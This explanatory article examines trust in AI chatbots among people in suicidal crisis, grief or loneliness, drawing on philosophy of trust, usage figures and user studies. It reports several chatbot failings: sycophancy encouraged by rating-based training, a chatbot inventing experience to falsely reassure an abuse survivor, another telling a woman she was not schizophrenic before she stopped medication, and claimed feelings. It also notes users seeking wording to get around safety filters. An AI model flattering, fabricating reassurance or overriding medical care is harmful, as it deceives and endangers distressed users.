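# Trust in AI chatbots during suicidal crisis, grief and loneliness

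## What it means to trust a chatbot, and who does so in distress

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Most current ones run on large language models, which learn from very large collections of text how to produce a fitting reply. People mainly use chatbots for work, study and everyday questions, but some also tell them about suicidal thoughts, a death in the family or a long stretch of loneliness, and some of those people come to trust the chatbot. Philosophers disagree about what this trust consists of, which is a separate question from whether a chatbot deserves it.

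A woman who thinks her boyfriend is about to leave might be awake past one in the morning, not wanting to wake a friend. She might type the whole story into a chatbot, get a kind answer within seconds, and ask whether to hold on to the relationship or step back. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people who use AI companions, had a very similar conversation. She said it made her sad to be talking to an AI because "it feels like I don't have anyone else to ..." Her remark leaves open whether she trusted the chatbot or used it because nothing else was available, and, if she did trust it, whether she was right to.

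### Trust and reliance

A person relies on something when she acts on the assumption that it will work, without expecting goodwill or commitment from it. She trusts it when she is willing to be vulnerable to it because she expects it to act well towards her. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier argued that someone who trusts counts on another's goodwill, while someone who only relies may count on another's habit, fear or self-interest. Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because he did not keep his routine for their sake.

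Baier wrote that trust can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later philosophers often shorten this to betrayal alone, and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* objects that this leaves out half of what Baier wrote. The idea of being let down is useful here because a chatbot that misses a hint of suicidal intent may let a user down badly without anyone having betrayed her.

Baier also holds that people usually trust someone *with* something. In her example, a person who confides troubles to a friend trusts her with knowledge of their affairs, but not with managing them. The friend should listen and keep the confidence, and should not try to remove the source of the worry without asking. Unless she is sworn to secrecy, she has some discretion about when to tell others. A suicidal person who confides in a chatbot trusts it with the same sort of knowledge, but it is much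 harder to decide how much discretion the chatbot should have to tell others.

Philosophers disagree about whether trust involves expecting goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* lists objections to the idea, including that people trust strangers to behave decently without supposing that the strangers feel anything for them. Some philosophers therefore replace the goodwill in Baier's account with a commitment or an obligation. On either view, the person who trusts expects more than reliable behavior.

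In organisational psychology, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) similarly defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The paper argues that predictability is not enough for trust, since a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees are still unwilling to bring it to him. It also points out that people will cooperate with a party they do not trust when they lack alternatives. Someone who confides in a chatbot because they have no one else may be showing need more than trust, and an observer who sees only the conversation cannot easily tell which.

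Some people use AI without trusting it. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, cited in Jaidka and Cai's *Why we believe chatbots* (2026), two thirds used AI regularly but fewer than half were willing to trust it.

### Whether a machine is a fit object of trust

Chatbots seem to be the wrong kind of thing to trust if trust requires goodwill and goodwill requires a will. The philosopher Karen Jones wrote in 1996 that "one can only trust things that have wills", a line quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", a charge that *Keep Trusting* answers.

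*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Ryan lists five components of trust: confidence that the other party will do what it is trusted to do, belief in its competence, vulnerability to it, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that it acts from goodwill or from a commitment. AI systems can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because they have no emotions and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do. Ryan's practical worry is that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the people who build and use it.

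Other philosophers ask less of the trustee. Song, Savulescu and Dunn (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, describe a proposal by Simion and Kelp that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet one's obligations. On this view, an artefact's obligations come from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a history of doing successfully. Song and colleagues credit Carter with the objection that something without consciousness or intentions may not be able to have obligations. *Caveat usor Trust and Epsitemic Vigilance towards AI* (2023) takes a middle position and treats one form of trust as an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops asking whether the thing is doing its job. This fits some people's late-night use of chatbots, but a person can take the same attitude to a bathroom scale, so it doesn't capture the expectation of care.

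Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate trust, which is the user's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the other party. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to a trustee whom the truster *perceives* as acting with volition, and perceptions can be wrong. So Ryan may be right that a chatbot has no goodwill, and the woman at one in the morning may still trust it in the full sense because she expects goodwill from it. Ryan would call this misplaced trust, which seems correct. Calling it mere reliance would misdescribe her state of mind and hide how she could get hurt.

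Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that people who know they are talking to a machine still experience the relationship as one of trust. They add that "reliance" is also an awkward term if it means counting on law-like regularity, because AI systems are opaque and sometimes do what neither users nor developers intended.

The company behind a chatbot is usually seen as the party that could betray the user. Unlike the software, a company can make promises and answer for breaking them. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) describes a "duality of trust", in which people rely on the technology and trust its supplier. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* goes further and treats all talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it. For Manzini and colleagues, the assistant must be capable of what it is supposed to do and fit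 the user's values and interests, and its developers must have the competence, motives and commitments to make it so.

A chatbot's provider can also change the software overnight. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, describes a three-way relationship between user, AI system and provider, in which the provider decides how the AI responds and can alter or end it from outside the conversation. In February 2023 Luka, the company behind the companion app Replika, removed sexual roleplay in an update, and users who had talked to the same companion for months found it "cold" or "a different person". Some described the change as a betrayal, which makes sense if they meant that Luka had betrayed them.

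This answer seems right about responsibility but is weaker as psychology. A frightened person at night is probably not thinking about a company's commitments, and someone who distrusts technology firms may still trust the character on the screen. Lange notes that the product encourages this trust, because the user addresses a named partner with a steady personality and sees no third party. The user expects goodwill from the character, but only the company could supply anything like it. Baier's remark about shopkeepers applies here. A customer may trust a shopkeeper to want her unharmed, at least as long as that wish does not get in the way of his profits.

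### When trust is warranted

Trust is warranted when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy in the matter at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this well-grounded trust and distinguishes it from justified trust, which rests on good evidence. A user whose chatbot has been sensible for a year has decent evidence for trusting it, but if it would fail her in a crisis, her trust in it for that purpose is not well-grounded. Another user may trust a safe chatbot only because its manner is pleasant, in which case the trust is well-grounded but not justified. Jaidka and Cai report a stricter test from computing research, under which trust is warranted only when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. The second user's trust fails that test even though the chatbot is safe.

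Manzini and colleagues accept that actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but they base their account on evidence of trustworthiness because users have nothing else to go on. Users have less of this evidence than developers do, particularly about what a system optimises for and which safety checks it has passed. Jaidka and Cai observe that regulation, licensing and audits fill that gap for medicines and air travel. Nothing comparable fills it for a chatbot's answers, and the cues users rely on come from the same system that writes the answers.

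The phrase "in the matter at stake" is also important, because a chatbot might deserve trust as a listener on a bad evening but not as the only safeguard for someone planning suicide.

### Three kinds of chatbot

What a user can reasonably expect from a chatbot depends partly on what its makers built it to do. Companion apps, such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi, offer a friend, partner or confidant. According to Lange, their makers cultivate attachment through persistent memory, named personas, intimacy that grows in stages, and training aimed at continued engagement.

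People use general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for many tasks, and often begin using them for emotional support on their own initiative. In *The Code That Binds Us* (2024), Manzini, Keeling and colleagues imagine a young person who is learning to code with an AI tutor and begins to tell it about private troubles in the hope of support. A developer then has trouble deciding whether the norms of a tutor or those of a confidant should apply. Developers can also blur the line between general chatbots and companion apps. By late 2025, xAI had added companion personas to its general chatbot Grok.

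Clinically designed chatbots, such as Woebot and Wysa, aim to deliver psychotherapy techniques. Older ones follow rules and give scripted replies, while newer ones generate their own text, which makes them more personal and human-like. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* finds that information on the quality and safety of these products is limited, although studies suggest that they help with common mental illnesses. In *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots*, a diary study of Woebot and Wysa users, one participant gave a reason for trusting Woebot that resembles Baier's example of the friend: "It will not speak out about what I said." Another thought that Woebot "seems" very private. These remarks show what the users believed they were entrusting and to what sort of listener, but they are not evidence of how the company handles data.

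Much of a chatbot's manner comes from training on human ratings, a process outlined in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). A developer first trains a model on a large body of text. People then rate samples of its answers, and the developer uses those ratings to train a second model, called a preference model, to predict how much people will like a given answer. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score well with the preference model. Many developers now also use artificial training data generated from written principles, but human ratings remain central. These ratings can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Most ratings also record what a person liked at the time, which may differ from what served that person a month later. Because training favours replies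 that people rate highly, a warm reply to a frightened user is poor evidence of goodwill.

### How many people, and how anyone would know

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated the percentage of users who show certain signs of distress or attachment in a given week. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converted two of the percentages into head counts, and the remaining head count below uses the same calculation.

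| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (a wider category that includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

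One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total.

OpenAI itself warns that small changes in method can shift the numbers a great deal, and the arithmetic of rare events shows why. Let $p$ be the true share of users in a category, $s$ the share of those users whom the detector catches, and $f$ the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then $sp + f(1-p)$. Suppose that the 0.15% for suicidal planning is a plain count of flagged users. If the detector catches 80% of real cases and wrongly flags only one other user in a thousand, the true share is about 0.06%, or half a million people, and two flags in three are false. If it catches half of the real cases and wrongly flags one in ten thousand, the true share is about 0.28%, or 2.2 million people. Both detectors would produce the same headline. (The error rates here are invented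 for illustration. OpenAI's post gives neither of them, though it says that useful detection means tolerating some false positives.)

The figures support only an order-of-magnitude estimate that, in the autumn of 2025, probably about a million people a week were writing to ChatGPT in terms that suggested suicidal planning. They do not measure whether ChatGPT made anyone better or worse, or what happened to anyone afterwards, and they exclude people who kept their intentions to themselves. A weekly rate also does not give the number of different people who write this way in a year, and OpenAI cautions that its later measurements may not be comparable with these. Figures from other companies are in different units. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, found signs of severe vulnerability in roughly one in 300 Claude conversations, a figure that counts conversations rather than people and covers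 far more than suicidal crisis.

These rates don't measure trust either, since a person may type out a plan to end her life without expecting anything from the chatbot. Surveys that ask whether people have chosen a chatbot over a person come a little closer. In Robb and Mann's 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, which Lange cites, 72% had used an AI companion, and one in three said they had chosen one over a real person for a serious conversation.

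## How trust forms during distress

Most people who confide in a chatbot were already using it for something else. They rarely choose it as a confidant the way they might choose a therapist. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine traced how 24 adults came to use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for emotional support at least once a week.

For two weeks, the participants filled in an online diary form after each emotional conversation with the chatbot, explaining why they had turned to it, how they felt before and afterwards, and what had affected their trust. They wrote 92 entries. All 24 then gave an interview, and 22 shared a total of 75 chat transcripts, which let the researchers compare what people said about a chatbot with what it had written to them.

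The researchers accepted only people who were not taking mental health medication, and most of those who finished were young people living in UK cities. The diaries typically described stress, procrastination and conflict with other people, though some troubles were more serious (one participant had cut off an abusive relative). So the study mainly describes how trust forms during ordinary unhappiness. Trust may form in much the same way during a suicidal crisis, but we can't know that from this study.

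### From everyday tool to confidant

Trust usually starts with familiarity. Nine participants said they had first used the chatbot for other things and began emotional conversations "accidentally" or "almost as a joke". Some had been sceptical at first, and one had seen no point in sharing feelings with a robot. By the time they confided in the chatbot, it had already helped them with other things. Eleven said they trusted it more after checking its answers, for instance by finding that it agreed with their doctor. This is a sensible way to test a source of information, but a chatbot that gets medical facts right may still respond badly to someone who says she wants to die.

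Users then disclose personal information, which is easier with a chatbot than with a person. Seventeen participants felt safer from judgement or gossip with a chatbot. One explained that it "can't have thoughts or feelings or opinions of its own". Ryan gave this lack of a mind as a reason why nobody can really trust a chatbot, but it made talking easier for these users. The software also encouraged disclosure by asking a personal question within its first three messages in 42 of the 75 conversations.

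The chatbot's replies are warm and seem written for the recipient. In most participants' transcripts, it named the feeling they had described, called it normal or understandable, and praised how they were coping. It also picked up their way of talking, calling one participant "mate" and another "brother". Its messages averaged 266 words, and the users' averaged 38. Some people found this overwhelming, but few friends would write so much in reply to a couple of lines.

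Twenty-two of the 24 participants reported that difficult feelings gave way to better ones during or after a conversation, and some found it a relief just to type everything out. Volpato and colleagues think these shifts in mood probably brought people back to the chatbot. Participants wrote their diary entries within a few hours, so the entries don't show whether the relief lasted. A large randomised trial by Luettgau and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it does. Up to 79% of participants followed a language model's advice after one 20-minute session, but two to three weeks later they had gained no measurable well-being from doing so.

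Finally, the person returns, and returning becomes a habit. Eleven participants described using the chatbot more as their trust grew, and feeling closer to it. One said that after six months the conversations started more or less automatically, without much thought about the subject. The chatbot encouraged this too, since half of the participants received repeated reminders that it was always available. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a similar pattern among users of companion apps, some of whom came to depend on the chatbot for advice after it had supported them repeatedly. (Attachment that builds over months raises further problems, which belong with companion apps.)

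This sequence comes largely from the memories of people who kept using chatbots. Anyone who tried confiding in one, disliked it and stopped would not have qualified for the study, so it doesn't show how often familiarity leads to trust. Volpato and colleagues also point out that familiarity can feel like trust even when a person has never weighed the benefits of depending on something against the risks.

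### Knowing that it is a machine

Almost all the participants could explain that they were talking to software. Twenty-two of them thought of the chatbot as what the researchers call an "artificial human", which feels like a person to talk to but works by processing information. One participant, whom the study calls Syrl, said that the chatbot does not understand her meaning "on a semantic or an emotional level", but in the same interview she called it "my friend, maybe like, you know, best friend."

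Many participants felt that their control over the conversation protected them. Seventeen had learned to shape the replies through instructions and feedback, and 21 said they were in charge or judged the answers for themselves. This control probably does help people who use a chatbot as a kind of journal. Participants who did so wrote longer messages, spent time working out what they thought, and tended to be more aware that the result depended on their own effort.

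Users can control how a chatbot replies without controlling whether it is right. One participant liked the chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Another felt unseen by its replies, rewrote the standing instructions, and reported in her next diary entry that she felt "more seen". Both had reason to expect a more agreeable reply, but neither had learned anything about how the chatbot would handle a serious problem. Trust built this way fails the stricter test of warranted trust, which requires a system's actual trustworthiness to cause the trust.

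Feeling in control also affects whom people blame. Many participants thought the user was mainly responsible for a bad outcome. The researchers note that most of them were thinking of a generic user when they answered. Participants might judge differently if a chatbot had harmed them.

Volpato and colleagues suggest that the chatbots' language discourages people from remembering that they are dealing with a machine. The transcripts contain language that could have this effect. Eight participants received claims of presence or feeling, such as "I feel this in my bones" and "I'm so damn proud of you". Eleven received advice in a confident tone, sometimes with a label such as "the truth". But the study did not test what people had in mind while typing, and in interviews they could easily recall that they were dealing with a machine. It seems more likely that people still know this during a conversation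 but don't focus on it, and that it has little influence on how the replies feel.

The participant who had cut off an abusive relative illustrates why general knowledge may not be enough. In his interview Owen, as the study calls him, suspected that companies keep their chatbots comforting so as not to lose customers. In one of the transcripts, he worried that the relative would come looking for him. The chatbot replied that it had seen many people in that situation and that none of their abusers had found or harassed them, though it had no such experience. Someone can be suspicious of the whole industry and still be unable to check a reassurance like this, which he may badly want to believe.

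### What predicts trust in a larger sample

A study of 24 people can describe how trust grows but is too small to show which chatbot features matter most across a population. For *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in seven Western countries in November 2025. Of 4,641 valid respondents, 1,343 had used a chatbot for emotional support, with the proportion ranging from 20% in France to 59% in the UK. The analysis covers only these 1,343 users.

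The researchers fitted a structural equation model, which estimates several regressions together and treats each attitude as something that lies behind a group of questionnaire answers. They assumed that four perceptions of a chatbot affect how much people trust it and how much benefit they see in it, and that trust and benefit in turn affect how often they use it. Leaving out the error terms, the estimates were:

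$$\text{Trust} = 0.49\,P + 0.26\,S + 0.15\,H - 0.11\,B$$

$$\text{Benefit} = 0.14\,P + 0.31\,S + 0.26\,H - 0.30\,B$$

$$\text{Use} = 0.35\,\text{Trust} + 0.48\,\text{Benefit}$$

Here $P$ is perceived privacy, $S$ is personalisation, $H$ is how human the chatbot seems, and $B$ is perceived bias. All the variables are in standard deviations. If two users differ only in how they rate privacy, the one who rates it one standard deviation higher scores about half a standard deviation higher on trust.

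Multiplying the coefficients along the arrows estimates how strongly each perception is connected with use through trust and through benefit. For privacy, the route through trust contributes $0.49 \times 0.35 \approx 0.17$ and the route through benefit contributes $0.14 \times 0.48 \approx 0.07$, so about 70% of the connection runs through trust. The share for personalisation is about 40%. On these estimates, people who find a chatbot well adapted to them use it more, mainly because they find it useful and partly because they trust it.

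The large figure for privacy needs some caution. The privacy questions asked people whether they trust the chatbot to handle sensitive information safely and whether they feel safe sharing their emotions with it. Baier would probably have called both trust. The trust questions were mostly about whether the chatbot is credible and honest about its limits, and none mentioned goodwill. So the strongest path in the model partly connects one kind of trust with another. Amat-Lefort and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two measures may be "somewhat porous".

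The most striking result is that some people seem to use chatbots whether or not they trust them. The table gives the estimated effect of trust on use within each group. These estimates appear to be unstandardised, so they can be compared with one another but not with those in the equations above.

| Grouping | Effect of trust on use |
|---|---|
| Age | 18–34: 0.42; 35–44: 0.71; 45 and over: 0.17 (not significant) |
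| Education | No degree: 0.08 (not significant); undergraduate degree: 0.56; postgraduate or professional degree: 0.51 |
| Self-rated social standing | Low: 0.15 (not significant); middle: 0.36; high: 0.48 |

Amat-Lefort and colleagues conclude that older users, poorer users and those without a degree "bypass" trust and use chatbots for their practical benefits. The results for age and education are fairly firm. The result for poorer users is exploratory, because the overall test for differences by social standing was not significant ($p = 0.080$) and the difference in the effect of trust was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. "Poorer" here means people who placed themselves on the lowest four rungs of a ten-rung social ladder, whatever their income.

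In the firmer results, users aged 45 and over who trusted the chatbot more did not clearly use it more often. This doesn't show that older people distrust chatbots, since a 60-year-old might trust one completely and use it once a month. Trust and perceived benefit were also closely correlated, which makes it hard to separate their effects on use.

Still, the result fits Mayer and colleagues' point that people without alternatives will cooperate with a party they don't trust. Someone who can't afford a therapist may use a chatbot because it is available at night and doesn't judge. The survey doesn't show how much cost matters, because the researchers dropped their question about it when they refined the questionnaire.

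The survey also measured everything at one time, so the direction from trust to use is the researchers' assumption. Some of Volpato's participants said their use grew as they gained trust, but the survey data could also arise if frequent use made people more trusting.

### Whether distress changes how people take advice

Evidence is mixed on whether distress makes people trust chatbots more. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025), a study of Chinese middle-school students, found that the more resilient students trusted chatbots more. Some of the less resilient students felt ambivalent about AI and preferred to cope alone or turn to people. By contrast, research by Wang and colleagues on social anxiety, which Volpato and colleagues cite, found that people with more severe anxiety came to trust AI because it seemed empathetic and non-judgemental, while those with milder symptoms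 were put off by its inaccuracy and poor memory. Neither study compared people in acute distress with people who were coping.

Alternatively, distress may weaken people's ability to judge what they are told. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025) review research on this in *The Agony of Opacity* and conclude that distressed people find it harder to take in and reflect on new information, and jump to conclusions more easily. They also conclude that distressed people may accept new information as fact and act on it as an instruction, especially when it seems to come from an authority. If this is right, people are worst at judging a chatbot when they most depend on it. The studies behind these claims vary a good deal in quality and relevance.

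The claim about reflection has the best support. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Shields and colleagues found that acute stress impaired working memory, which holds information in mind during a task, and cognitive flexibility, which lets people switch between ways of thinking. The effects on inhibition, the ability to suppress a response or ignore a distraction, were mixed. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected to how they had classified the inhibition tasks, and Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the classification, so the disagreement is mainly about inhibition. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes a second meta-analysis, on stress and decisions under uncertainty. One possible explanation given for its results is that stressed people may decide without considering all the options. A person with impaired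 working memory will probably find it harder to keep in mind the reasons to doubt a comforting message while reading it.

The claim about hasty conclusions is much weaker. Pendse and colleagues cite *Jumping to conclusions about the beads task* (Ross, McKay and colleagues, 2015), which pooled data from 2,238 people. In this task, people see beads drawn one by one from a hidden jar and decide which of two jars they come from. Those who decide after very few beads count as jumping to conclusions. People with more delusional thinking asked for slightly fewer beads, but the correlation was only −0.10. A later meta-analysis, *Jumping to conclusions and delusional ideation* (2025), concluded that the two are unrelated or that the usual tests measure them badly. Both studies examined delusional thinking, which is different from distress, so they are weak evidence about people who are grieving or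 suicidal.

The main evidence on how anxiety affects the use of advice comes from eight experiments in *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012). Anxious participants sought and followed advice more than participants in a neutral mood did, apparently because anxiety lowered their confidence in themselves. They also failed to tell good advice from bad, or to discount advisers who had a conflict of interest. This would be very worrying in a person who asks a commercial chatbot what to do. However, the effect did not extend to other negative emotions, so it may apply to a panicking person but not to a bereaved one. The experiments also studied passing anxiety, of the kind that Schweitzer told Knowledge at Wharton "all of us experience for periods of time", which is very different from a suicidal crisis.

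The data behind this source may also be unreliable. In 2023 Harvard University asked journals to retract four other articles that Gino had co-written, over concerns about data tampering. Gino denies wrongdoing and sued the university. Six of her co-authors then set up a website, Many Co-Authors, to record where the data in their joint papers came from. On its page for the advice experiments, Brooks and Schweitzer both report that Gino was involved in collecting the data for five of the eight experiments, and that they don't know whether she was for the other three. Neither has the data needed to reproduce any of the results. The findings could still be correct, but this is a good reason not to rely much on them until someone repeats the experiments.

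Cingl (2018), in *Social learning under acute stress*, found that stress did not change how much weight people gave to other people's decisions. He put 140 people through either a stressful procedure or a harmless one, and three measures, including heart rate and the hormone cortisol, confirmed that the stressful one raised stress. Watching what others decide is not quite the same as taking advice, so the experiment doesn't refute Gino and colleagues, but it makes a general effect of stress less likely.

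Pendse and colleagues base their point about authority on two studies of suggestibility under interrogation, one of anxious patients and one of American special operations personnel. It isn't clear that the results apply to chatbots, which mostly agree with people rather than pressing them to agree as an interrogator does.

Stress probably makes careful thinking harder, and anxiety may make people readier to follow advice, but the evidence doesn't show that distressed people are gullible in general. Many people in Luettgau's trial followed a chatbot's advice after 20 minutes, so distressed people may do the same without being unusually gullible.

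### The missing opening talk

To prevent some of these problems, therapists begin treatment by explaining what they will and will not do, a standard practice called role induction. According to Pendse and colleagues, a therapist may explain how the relationship differs from a friendship or a romance, why the sessions take the form they do, and what a client who feels unsupported can do. The therapist also describes the limits of confidentiality before the client reveals anything sensitive.

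People who start using a chatbot for practical tasks and later confide in it are usually not told, as a therapist might tell them at the outset, that they are the authority on their own experience. In one set of interviews that Pendse and colleagues cite, none of the participants had first used a chatbot for mental health, and several had started with programming. The chatbot had answered as an expert on code, often with more knowledge than they had, and could then answer the same way about their own lives, with much less. One user in another study described ChatGPT's emotional advice as "pure science". In a review of psychosis cases by Morrin and colleagues, a woman stopped taking her medication after a chatbot told her that she "wasn't actually schizophrenic". A therapist who had explained at the outset that she was the authority on her own experience would have made it easier for her to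 disagree, though a case like hers also calls for a doctor.

Without an opening talk, people tend to discover a chatbot's limits by running into them. In several studies that Pendse and colleagues review, users felt shocked and rejected when a safety mechanism cut off a sensitive conversation, particularly when they couldn't see why that subject was forbidden and others were not. Some then looked for wording that would get around the restriction. One of Volpato's participants described a traumatic childhood experience to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's content filter flagged the message. Someone who has just told a secret for the first time may feel let down, in Baier's sense, by such a response, even though the filter worked as its designers intended.

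A less obvious problem is that some users expect a chatbot to keep what they confide private, though nobody has discussed confidentiality with them. One of Volpato's participants thought a chatbot unlikely to "spill information to someone without my permission".

Pendse and colleagues accept that people turn to chatbots partly because doing so feels casual and low-stakes, and that extra hurdles make people more likely to drop out of care. They propose that a chatbot should offer role induction, an explanation of its role, when it detects that a conversation is turning to mental health. By then, however, the user may already have told it something they would have kept private if they had known its limits. The case for role induction also rests on interviews and reported harms, without comparing chatbot users who had received such an explanation with users who had not.

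## Whether trust given in distress is considered judgement

People who gradually start confiding in a chatbot may never have decided to trust it. Their trust might still express their own judgement, which would make the chatbot's influence over them easier to justify. A considered judgement is one that a person makes in conditions that favour sound judgement and would stand by after informed reflection. Philosophers have several tests for which judgements and desires have this sort of authority, and applying them to trust given in the same late-night conversation can lead to different conclusions.

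### Four tests

The term "considered judgement" comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who had to decide which moral opinions a theory of justice should fit. He chose those in which our moral capacities are "most likely to be displayed without distortion". Rawls sets aside judgements that we make hesitantly, or "when we are upset or frightened", or when we stand to gain from them (quoted in Edward, 2022, *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* sums up his conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide correctly. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, lists tiredness and intoxication among the distortions and excludes any judgement that rests on a factual error.

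Rawls set out his conditions for judgements about justice, so applying them to trust stretches them a little. His first version, in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), does not fit, because it required the judge to be immune from the foreseeable consequences of the judgement, and nobody deciding whether to confide in a chatbot is. The later version fits better, since fear can distort judgements about whom to confide in as well as judgements about what is fair. The woman who asked a chatbot about her boyfriend at one in the morning was upset, probably tired, and hoping for comfort, so her trust meets Rawls's conditions poorly.

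Failing Rawls's conditions for considered judgement doesn't make trust given in distress a mistake. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, describe these conditions as a weak filter that removes obvious sources of error but doesn't show that the remaining judgements are true. They would drop the filter, because it also removes judgements worth keeping, and would weigh doubtful judgements against everything else the person believes. Edward discusses an example from Kelly and McGrath, in which a person of colour judges that she should not receive lesser consideration because of her colour. She has a strong interest in this being true, but it would be absurd to ask her to set the judgement aside for that reason.

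A frightened person's judgement that she needs help tonight seems similar. Edward replies on Rawls's behalf that the person of colour could reach the same principle from judgements in which she has less at stake, such as that a university should not dismiss a man for having a tattoo. Something like this works for the frightened person too. If she has long thought, on calm days, that people in danger should tell someone, her judgement tonight has support that doesn't depend on her current state of mind. But that long-held view doesn't settle whether she should tell a chatbot.

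Harry Frankfurt's test depends on how a person's desires relate to one another, regardless of mood. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a wish for a particular desire to be the one you act on. An addict may want a drug but also want not to act on that desire. A man who opens a chatbot every night and hates doing so is in much the same position. A woman who has always been ashamed to ask for help, but is glad to find herself asking, passes the test no matter how frightened she is or how little she knows about the software.

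Philosophers disagree about what endorsing a desire involves. In *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, Killmister lists views on which it means having a second-order desire in its favour, taking it to be a reason for action, or not feeling alienated from it. She argues that two forms of endorsement contribute to autonomy. A user might find it faintly humiliating to confide in software and still think she has good reason to do it. Whether she endorses her desire to confide then depends on which form of endorsement is meant.

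Another test is whether the person would still trust the chatbot if she knew all the relevant facts about it and the company, including who can read the conversation, what the developer trained the model to do, and how it has performed with people in crisis. The test makes more sense if the outcome stays uncertain, because someone who knew every reply and its consequences in advance would have no need to trust anything. Even then, nobody can observe what an imaginary, better-informed version of her would do. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, counts hypothetical consent among the less reputable ways of justifying an intervention, and prefers consent that the person actually gives afterwards.

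Retrospective endorsement is a person's approval of an earlier interaction once she is calmer. Its advantage is that she can actually give it. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are wagering that the child will later see the restriction as wise. The designers of a chatbot that urges frightened users to phone a relative are making a similar wager.

### A case on which the tests disagree

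Suppose Daniel has used a chatbot for two years to write tenders for his building firm. The firm fails, and one night he tells the chatbot that he doesn't want to be alive in the morning. It replies kindly and urges him to phone his brother, who comes over. Earlier in the conversation, Daniel had described his brother's drinking. He assumed nobody else could read it, but the company's terms allow staff to read conversations that its safety filter flags. For the next three months he talks to the chatbot most evenings, though he wishes he could stop. He tells his friends that it saved his life.

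Baier's point that people trust someone *with* something is useful here because the tests give different results for different things Daniel entrusted to the chatbot.

| What Daniel trusted it with | Rawls's conditions | Frankfurt's endorsement | Full information | Later approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to phone his brother | Fails: he was frightened and exhausted | Passes: he was glad to be asking for help | Passes: the facts gave him no reason to ignore it | Passes |
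| Details of his brother's drinking | Fails, for the same reason | Passes | Fails: he would have kept them to himself | Unclear: he still doesn't know that staff could read them |
| His evenings since | Could pass: he is calm enough to judge, if he ever stops to do so | Fails: he wishes he could stop | Depends on what the habit is doing to him | Passes: he praises the chatbot |

The trust that did Daniel the most good does badly under Rawls's conditions. His evenings meet the test of later approval, even though he doesn't want to spend them this way. The results differ because Rawls's conditions concern Daniel's state when he judged, Frankfurt's test concerns whether he identifies with what moved him, and the other two tests concern what he would think with more knowledge or more time.

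A considered judgement must be made in good conditions, and the person must be ready to stand by it after informed reflection. Daniel's trust that night was therefore not a considered judgement. He could still turn part of it into one by finding out who can read his conversations and thinking it over on an ordinary afternoon.

### The sceptical argument

Someone who doubts that trust like Daniel's gives a chatbot any authority can argue as follows:

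1. Trust entitles a system to influence a person only if the trust reflects her considered judgement.
2. Trust formed in acute distress does not reflect considered judgement.
3. So trust formed in acute distress does not entitle a system to influence her.

"Influence" here includes telling someone what to do, urging her to phone a relative or steering her away from a subject, when she is likely to go along because she trusts the source. Only answering a question doesn't count. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

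### Trust that nobody has thought about

The cases of children and emergency patients cast doubt on the claim that only considered trust entitles someone to influence the person who trusts them. A small child trusts her father without having judged anything, and he may still tell her to hold his hand near a road. A man with chest pains does what a paramedic tells him within a minute of meeting her. Neither the child nor the patient has made a considered judgement, but their trust may well be warranted because the father and the paramedic are in fact trustworthy in the matter at stake.

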